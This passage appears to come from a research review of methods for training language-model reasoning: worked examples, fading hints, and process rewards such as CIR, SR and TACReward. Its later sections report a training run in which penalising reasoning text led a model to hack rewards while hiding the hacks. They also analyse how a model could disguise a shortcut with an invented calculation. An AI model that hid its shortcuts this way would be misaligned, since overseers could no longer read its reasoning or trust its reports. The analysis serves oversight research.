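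A second experiment varied the content more directly. A program generated traces that ended in correct solutions but contained different numbers of backtracks, in which the trace enters a wrong branch, returns to the last valid point and continues. In Countdown, the model must reach a target by combining given numbers. In Arc-1D, it must work out how to transform a row of coloured cells. After SFT and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had these accuracies:

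| Backtracks in each trace | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| One | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| Two (five for sudoku) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| Three (ten for sudoku) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

The original model had solved 1.8% of Arc-1D problems, 0.4% of Countdown problems and no sudokus. On Countdown, one backtrack per trace was also best for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, so the number of backtracks clearly mattered there. Cai and colleagues infer that harder tasks need more backtracking, but the sudoku results are less consistent than that suggests. The 3B model scored zero with both one and ten backtracks, while the 7B model scored 20.8% with one and 28.0% with ten, so some of the zeros may reflect unstable training. Traces with more backtracks are also longer, which gives the model more text in which to compute.

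These results suggest that format is not the whole explanation on search problems. In the maze experiments of Valmeekam and colleagues, swapped traces helped small models trained from scratch but not a pretrained one. For the eight tasks of Yu and colleagues, the most informative test still missing is SFT on the same o3-mini traces, shuffled between problems.

### Whether the steps are correct

Neither CIR nor SR measures whether each step is true. People checked this in a 2022 experiment, before GRPO existed. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They counted wrong final answers and, separately, measured the share of correct answers whose trace contained a mistake.

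Their closest equivalent to sparse annotation began with five worked examples in the prompt, the only worked solutions supplied. The model generated 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those that reached the right answer, then repeated the cycle. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the human-written solutions in GSM8K's training set of about 7,100 problems. At test time, each model's final answer was the majority vote over 96 samples.

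| Training | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a faulty trace |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt, no training | 41.5% | not measured |
| Five examples, then training on correct answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| SFT, then training on correct answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |

Given five examples and a check on its answers, the model was almost as accurate as one given thousands of human solutions, but its reasoning was worse. In one faulty solution, it correctly worked out that a man uses six masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reached the right total.

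The trace figures are imprecise because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. For the model with five examples, the rate was 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. For SFT, the rates were 4.8% and 18.0%. The small increase in faulty traces when outcome training followed SFT was not statistically significant.

Uesato and colleagues concluded that low trace error requires feedback on the steps, or a learned reward model that imitates such feedback. They also expected mathematics to be a favourable case for outcome training, since a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. The later fall in trace validity in the maze experiments supports their caution about other domains.

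The 2022 method learned only from successful solutions, whereas GRPO also makes failed ones less likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero later showed that a strong pretrained model can start reinforcement learning without worked examples. Researchers have also begun testing whether a model uses its trace, a question Uesato and colleagues raised but did not measure. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that a few dozen traces can make reasoning more explicit and more influential, but neither team counted the false steps that remain after so little SFT followed by GRPO.

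### Starting a search or teaching a notation

Some projects use SFT to make success common enough for outcome rewards to work. *KnowCoder-A1* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by querying a database of facts. Stronger models wrote several attempts at each question, and a program kept the attempts that found a correct answer and based all their answers on query results. This produced 1,702 examples without anyone labelling individual steps. The examples could include failed queries and recoveries, whereas many agent datasets contain only ideal solutions.

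GRPO then rewarded the final answers, with partial credit for incomplete lists and a small bonus for formatting. The scores below are F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the correct answers and adds few wrong ones.

| Test set | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 56.7 | 77.2 |
| CWQ | 50.5 | 68.3 |
| GrailQA | 63.1 | 80.5 |

The share of successful attempts grew during GRPO, including attempts that recovered from an error or an empty result. Penalizing certain bad steps lowered the final scores. These results show how much GRPO added to the fine-tuned model, but not how much the 1,702 examples added, because Chen and colleagues report no run of GRPO without them.

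In other projects, the examples teach little more than a notation. *MAVEN* (Gao and Marttinen, 2026) trains models to answer questions about long documents by adding passages to a list of evidence, linking them and dropping misleading ones. It uses 2,000 demonstrations to teach these commands. At most a fifth of them contain a "drop", and in those the teacher model added a misleading passage on purpose and then removed it.

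On LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long texts, this SFT stage barely changed overall accuracy. It went from 29.9% to 30.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 38.0% to 38.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 43.7% to 42.2% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Scores rose much more after reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each command. The demonstrations were meant to let the model produce valid commands that later training could reward, so accuracy at this stage is not a full measure of their usefulness. The results show that a large set of examples can change the form of a trace without improving the answers.

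*InftyThink+* (2026) similarly uses SFT to teach a model to pause and summarise its reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it when to pause and what to keep. However, *AdaReasoner* (2026), which trains models to use tools on images, found that SFT helped on tasks with well-defined solutions but could restrict exploration on more open ones, where reinforcement learning alone may do better.

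### Hints that fade

SFT shows the model examples once, before GRPO begins. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO) uses worked solutions during training, and only for problems that the model fails. It uses few of these solutions but may still require many annotations, because every problem that might need a hint must have a reference solution.

The model first tries every problem without help. If all its attempts at a problem fail, the next pass through the data reveals the first part of the reference solution as a hint, and further failures reveal more. A success removes one part from the hint. In each pass the model also tries the problem without the hint, and GRPO trains on those attempts. If a hinted attempt scores higher than all the unaided ones, the model is trained on it by SFT, with the hint deleted from the prompt. The model therefore learns to produce its own successful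 solution without help, rather than to imitate the reference.

Suppose the model makes K unaided attempts, each with a chance p of success, and M hinted attempts, each with a chance s. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ(1 − s)ᴹ

Without hints, the chance of at least one success in the same number of attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ⁺ᴹ, so hints help exactly when s is greater than p. With four attempts of each kind, p = 1/1,000 and s = 1/10, the chance is 35%, compared with 0.8% for eight unaided attempts. The condition s > p concerns only finding a correct answer, so a hint that gives the answer away meets it easily, even if the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

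The schedule withdraws hints gradually. With four attempts per problem, the hint shrinks on average once the model's unaided success rate passes about 16%. In a simplified model with two possible responses, the paper proves that expected training time grows at most in proportion to log(1/p) with hints and at least in proportion to 1/p without them, where p is now the initial success rate. The proof assumes that strong enough hints always give a reasonable chance of success.

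A simulation tested what happens when the reference solutions are unreliable. Hard problems required four difficult decisions, and the references were wrong about three of the eight types of decision. These were the accuracies on new hard problems, without hints:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning plus imitation of the reference | 12.8% |
| Full solution always visible | 1% (chance) |
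| RGPO | 99.5% |

Imitating the references also taught the model their mistakes. RGPO avoided this because it kept a hinted attempt only if the result was correct, and without that filter it did no better than imitation. It accepted an average of only 7.4 hinted attempts per run, which was enough because the same decisions recurred across problems, so one success could help with many problems. In the simulation, a wrong decision led to a wrong answer, but on real problems faulty reasoning can still reach a correct answer and pass the filter.

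The paper then trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems for three passes, with four hinted and four unaided attempts per problem. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 16.1% before training, 19.7% after GRPO and 26.8% after RGPO. The best earlier method for guiding failed attempts reached 21.8%. On three tests of science and general knowledge, the average stayed at 28.3% after GRPO and rose to 32.2% after RGPO. These tests scored only the answers, so they don't show whether the traces were valid or whether the model used them.

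Real models also learned a shortcut when the full solution stayed visible throughout training. The training reward rose quickly, but the model often copied the answer in a few tokens, and it did worse than a model trained with RGPO once the hints were gone.

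## Rewarding the intermediate steps directly

Worked examples and hints change which traces a model samples, but GRPO still scores only the final answer. A process reward changes the score by including the intermediate steps. This could make the model more accurate, because training would no longer depend on final results to identify which steps mattered. It could also improve the reasoning without changing accuracy. So far, the evidence is stronger for better reasoning than for higher accuracy.

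### The cost of scoring every segment

Singh and colleagues tested whether step rewards still improve accuracy once the compute they require is counted. Their main process reward needs no annotation. They cut each rollout into six segments at five fixed positions. From each cut, the model writes four new continuations, and the share that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point. A segment's credit is the estimate at its end minus the estimate at its start. For example, suppose a segment contains the sums for the two routes on the map. If two of the four continuations from its start succeed, and all four from its end do, the segment gets +0.5.

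This is a Monte Carlo estimate of the summed token advantages over a segment. GRPO's hidden step rewards estimate something similar, but only where rollouts begin with the same tokens. The new continuations provide evidence about points deep in the trace.

The continuations also use a lot of tokens. If the cuts are evenly spaced and each continuation is as long as the text it replaces, one continuation from every cut uses as many tokens as 2.5 full rollouts, and four from every cut use as many as ten. Counting the original rollout, ten of every eleven tokens go to continuations, which agrees with the 91% that Singh and colleagues measured.

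They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the harder problems in the MATH benchmark. After the same number of updates, the model with the Monte Carlo reward was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO. But a budget of 12.25 million generated tokens paid for 584 updates with GRPO and only 50 with the Monte Carlo reward. The table shows how far the reward trailed GRPO when both had the same budget:

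| Continuations per cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 4 | −14.3 points | −7.8 points |

The gaps are smaller at equal training time because software can generate continuations in large batches, and the model never trains on them.

In a further study, each method had as much training time as GRPO needed to use up its token budget. None of the four step-reward methods tested beat GRPO. The closest two trailed by 1.1 points, and for one of them the difference could have been due to chance. Singh and colleagues also tried predicting the chance of success from the model's internal states, which needs no continuations. With equal tokens, one version of this method finished 0.4 points behind GRPO and the other finished 0.7 points ahead, but both were behind when training time was equal.

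The models were small, with at most four billion parameters, and the runs were short, with budgets of 8 to 35 million tokens. In the main setting, 73% of the first rollouts hit the 380-token limit, so every model was partly learning to finish in time. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens shrank from 14.3 points to 6.6. The researchers also adapted published methods instead of reproducing them. VinePPO, for example, uses nine continuations at every reasoning step, and its developers reported that it outperformed GRPO. Longer traces could favor either GRPO or the methods that use continuations, because they make GRPO's credit noisier but also make each continuation use more tokens.

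Accurate credit can still do harm if it is weighted too heavily. In a separate study with equal numbers of updates, adding the Monte Carlo reward at a weight of 1 or less changed performance by no more than three points. A weight of 5 lowered performance by 12.4 points, even though the reward's updates still pointed in nearly the best direction, according to an independent estimate.

Choosing better training problems was a more effective use of computing power. With the same number of tokens, training on problems with a predicted success rate near one half raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Most of the gain came early in training, and ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of this method.

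The Monte Carlo reward would not correct false reasoning either. In the earlier map example, the false total 2 + 5 = 9 would receive a credit of +0.09 because it made success more likely. The Monte Carlo reward reinforces the same steps as the final score, only with less noise.

### The right class with the wrong evidence

A reward needs a standard other than success to improve the reasoning itself. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2026) takes its standard from clinical genetics. Experts at the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen) judge how well the scientific literature supports a link between a gene and a disease, on a scale from "no known disease relationship" to "definitive". They also record the kinds of experimental evidence in each article, such as an animal model of the disease. These records supplied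 step labels for all 931 training cases.

The researchers compared two set-ups. In the single-agent set-up, one model reads the abstracts, can fetch full articles, and writes a list of evidence and a class. In the multi-agent set-up, a supervisor decides which of six specialised models should read which article, then chooses a class from their reports. GRPO trains only the supervisor.

The outcome reward is 4(1 − 0.5d), where d is the number of levels between the predicted class and the correct one. The process reward is

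8s³ − 4 − 0.5e

Here e is the number of malformed calls to other models or tools. The score s is an F1 score, as in the KnowCoder-A1 results, computed over pieces of evidence for the single agent and over calls to the specialised models for the supervisor. Cubing s makes the reward strict, so a score of 0.5 with no malformed calls earns −3, close to the minimum of −4. The combined reward weights the outcome and the process equally.

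These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 220 test cases from expert panels that did not appear in training:

| Set-up | Measure | Before training | Outcome reward only | Outcome and process rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Correct class | 21.4% | 77.7% | 78.2% |
| Single agent | Evidence F1 | 0.171 | 0.164 | 0.575 |
| Multi-agent | Correct class | 31.4% | 78.6% | 75.0% |
| Multi-agent | Exactly the right calls | 18.6% | 11.4% | 39.5% |
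| Multi-agent | Call F1 | 0.467 | 0.383 | 0.485 |
| Multi-agent | Evidence F1 | 0.353 | 0.184 | 0.501 |

The difference between 77.7% and 78.2% is a single case. Across three model sizes and both set-ups, the models got between eight fewer and seven more classes right with the process reward. Evidence F1 rose in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.41. In the main results, the accuracy of the multi-agent Qwen3-4B stayed at 73.2%. The rise to 75.0% given in the abstract comes from a version in which the researchers had also fine-tuned the specialised models.

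Lee and colleagues write that outcome rewards alone consistently made the process scores worse than before training. Every F1 score did fall, but the share of cases with exactly the right evidence rose in four of the six comparisons.

The process reward clearly made the evidence more accurate, but the experiment does not test whether the model uses that evidence to choose the class. The model trained on outcomes alone classified 77.7% of cases correctly with an evidence F1 of only 0.164, so it hardly needed an accurate list of evidence to do so. The combined reward adds two separate scores, and a model could do well on both by choosing the class as before and also listing the right evidence.

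### Rewarding use and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues rewarded the link between trace and answer more directly. They added one of their own measures to the outcome reward:

r = r_out + α × SR, or r = r_out + β × CIR

SR is 1 if a second model reaches the same answer from the trace with and without the question. CIR measures how much the answer's probability changes when the trace is cut short. To save computing time, the trace is cut at every tenth of its length instead of after every token. Neither reward needs expert traces, and a weight of 1 worked best for both.

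With either reward, CIR and SR both ended well above their levels under the outcome reward alone, and accuracy stayed about the same. The traces contained more of the intermediate results the task required. The added rewards did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks that the model almost never solved before training. Fine-tuning on expert traces had raised accuracy as well as both scores. This makes sense because those traces show how to solve the problem, which is information that CIR and SR do not contain.

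The added reward also lets GRPO learn from groups in which every answer is right. Suppose all four rollouts for the map problem succeed, but a second model can follow only two of the traces. With the outcome reward alone, every advantage is zero. With the added reward at α = 1, the rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the two traces the second model can follow get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1.

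The same sum can reward clearly stated mistakes, because SR does not depend on whether the answer is correct. A clear trace that leads to the wrong route earns 0 + 1, as much as a vague trace followed by the right route. In a group where every answer is wrong, GRPO would reinforce the clearest wrong reasoning.

To check whether models were raising SR just by copying the question, Yu and colleagues used a stricter score, SR−, which removes paraphrases of the question, as well as the answer, from the trace. SR− also rose during training, so copying does not account for the whole improvement.

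The most convincing result is that rewarding one measure generally raised the other. If the model had merely found a way to inflate SR, there would be no obvious reason for it to depend more on its trace.

CIR is low when a model settles on its answer early in the trace, so rewarding CIR favours late decisions. If comparing the routes raises the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, CIR with ten cuts is about 0.48 when the comparison comes in the last tenth of the trace, but 0.11 when it comes by the third cut. The reward could therefore encourage the model to pad the trace before the decisive step and discourage it from checking its work afterwards.

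### Rewarding an outline

Another approach rewards the model for how it sets out to solve the problem. In *Plan Then Action*, Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a short outline, then detailed reasoning, then an answer. They call the outline a plan, but it is part of the reasoning trace, not the final plan that the verifier scores. Their method, PTA-GRPO, begins with SFT on 10,000 examples with outlines that a larger model wrote from existing solutions.

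During reinforcement learning, the model writes several outlines for each problem and several solutions from each outline. An outline's score is the share of its solutions that reach the right answer. If three of four solutions succeed after "work out both totals and compare them", and one of four succeeds after "start with the nearest town", the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. The method then turns the scores into rewards with a softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales them to add up to 1. In this example, the rewards are 0.62 and 0.38. For scores between 0 and 1, the softmax shrinks the differences between outlines, although Dou and colleagues say it amplifies them.

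Every solution receives its outline's reward, plus rewards for a correct answer, the required format and a length close to that of the shortest correct solution. These were the average accuracies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| SFT without outlines, then GRPO | 49.0% |
| PTA-GRPO without the outline reward | 49.9% |
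| PTA-GRPO | 53.0% |
| PTA-GRPO without SFT | 41.7% |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the outline reward, which added about three points. The gains over GRPO were smaller for stronger models, at 0.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.1 for Qwen3-14B. For Qwen3-8B, SFT with outlines alone had already reached 77.5%, slightly above the 77.2% after the full method.

The outline reward averages final scores that GRPO already has, so it adds no new information about the problem. Solutions written from the same outline share an opening, and GRPO's hidden step rewards already credit that opening with the average score of those solutions. PTA-GRPO ensures that solutions share openings and gives extra weight to the choice of outline.

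The score measures how often the model succeeds after an outline, so it can misjudge the outline itself. On a problem the model nearly always solves, an irrelevant outline scores as well as a useful one. An outline that gives away the answer would also score well, while a sound strategy that the model cannot yet carry out would score badly. With four solutions per outline, the score also depends on chance, and an outline that leads to success half the time would score 0 or 1 in one case out of eight.

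### Matching a teacher's process

TACReward, the method in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, scores the order of the steps by comparing the trace with one that a stronger teacher model wrote for the same problem. A language model first labels each step in both traces with one of 20 activities, such as "formulate strategy", "apply known formula" or "check validity". The method then compares the labeled traces using techniques from process mining, a field that checks records of business procedures against how those procedures are supposed to run.

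The method lines up the two sequences of activities so that as few as possible are left unmatched. The *fitness* is 1 minus the fraction of activities, counted across both sequences, that are unmatched. If the teacher's trace has five activities and the model's is identical except for a missing check, one of the nine activities is unmatched, so the fitness is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. A second measure, *precision*, falls if the structure of the model's trace allows activities that the teacher's trace does not contain at that point. The reward combines fitness and precision into a score between 0 and 1, which training adds to the rewards for accuracy and format.

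The paper tested the reward with four training algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 240 steps. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole rollouts, and RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Algorithm | Without TACReward | With TACReward |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.9% | 22.5% |
| GSPO | 17.2% | 30.7% |
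| RLOO | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| PPO | 22.3% | 20.8% |

The starting model averaged 19.4% on the same benchmarks. The paper's averages of 24.3% for that model and 32.5% for GSPO with TACReward include two extra benchmarks that the other rows leave out. Over half of the GSPO gain comes from one Korean university entrance exam, on which accuracy rose from 16.7% to 53.3%. After a short run with GRPO, the gain was about 2.5 points.

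Traces readily adapt to whatever the reward measures. Training on only the fitness half of the reward, which penalises missing steps, made traces longer, while training on only the precision half made them shorter. Both models were less accurate than the one trained on the combined reward.

TACReward doesn't check whether a step is correct. Rollouts 1 and 4 on the map both work out two totals and compare them, so they would get the same labels and the same score, even though rollout 4's sums are wrong. A correct solution that uses a different method could score lower than both. In the paper, correct solutions tend to score higher than incorrect ones, but this correlation does not mean that following the teacher's sequence made them correct.

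A weaker teacher also produced a usable reward. When the researchers replaced a teacher that solved 94% of a set of problems with one that solved 68%, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 49.8% to 44.2%. They conclude that the structure of a trace is informative even when its answer is wrong. Using a weaker teacher makes the method cheaper, but the model may learn to imitate the form of a mistaken argument. The list of activities applies only to mathematics, and other subjects may need their own.

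### Penalising what the model writes

A process reward can also penalise reasoning that developers do not want. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that the shortcuts were forms of reward hacking and that the small run did not contribute to any production model.

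| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% fall is in how often the model used certain terms, not how often it hacked. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept discussing hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave hacks unmentioned, though it comes from comparing existing runs and not from a repeated experiment.

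The reward explains why this happens. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and mentioning the shortcut reduces the reward by 0.5. The average rewards are then 0.3 for an honest attempt, 0.5 for an open shortcut and 1 for a silent one. GRPO will favour the silent shortcut, and a larger penalty only widens the gap between the silent and open shortcuts. A penalty based on the solution itself would lower the reward for both, but it requires a way to detect the shortcut without relying on the model to mention it.

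When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts, developers also lose the ability to find them by reading the trace. Dragan and Popa use the incident to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Models may differ in how easily they can hide such information. Cheng notes that Gemini models score higher than OpenAI's on a test of how well models can control their reasoning text.

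### Whether rewarding causal use avoids the problem

A CIR reward depends on how much cutting the trace changes the model's answer, not on particular words, so leaving out an admission of a shortcut does not raise it. If a model has settled on a shortcut before it starts writing, cutting the trace barely changes its answer and CIR is close to zero. The reward therefore discourages one kind of silent shortcut, in which the model has made its decision before writing the trace.

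But the incentive may be too weak. In the example above, suppose honest reasoning has a CIR of 0.5 and the silent shortcut has a CIR of 0. With β = 1, honest reasoning receives an average reward of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, still less than the shortcut's 1. It would receive the higher reward only if it succeeded more than half the time. A larger β would lower that threshold, but would also give more weight to CIR's errors, such as its bias toward late decisions.

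The model can also use a shortcut in its trace without disclosing it. For example, it might invent a calculation that ends in a leaked answer, then copy the result. If the model would not have given that answer without the calculation, CIR is high and the reward reinforces the deception.

SR and TACReward are closer to judging content. SR rewards a trace that leads a reader to the model's answer, but a tidy false derivation can do that too. TACReward rewards a sequence of steps that resembles a teacher's, regardless of what produced the answer. Unlike Google's run, neither penalises mentioning a shortcut, but both can favour traces that omit it if the result looks more like ordinary reasoning. The clinical reward is harder to satisfy with a plausible story because it compares the evidence with expert records, but it does not test whether the model used that evidence.

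Training on a measure also makes it less useful as a warning. Measures like CIR can reveal hidden shortcuts in models that weren't trained on those measures. After training with a CIR reward, a high score might mean that the model relies on its reasoning, or only that it has learned to write traces that score well. Developers can reduce this problem by excluding some measures from the reward, as Yu and colleagues did when they checked CIR in models trained on SR.

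Their experiments used puzzles with rule-based checkers and no planted shortcuts, so they do not show how these rewards affect training when a model can score higher by cheating. A direct test would add a hidden hint to the training problems, train one model with the CIR reward and one without it, and count how often each uses the hint without mentioning it in its reasoning.
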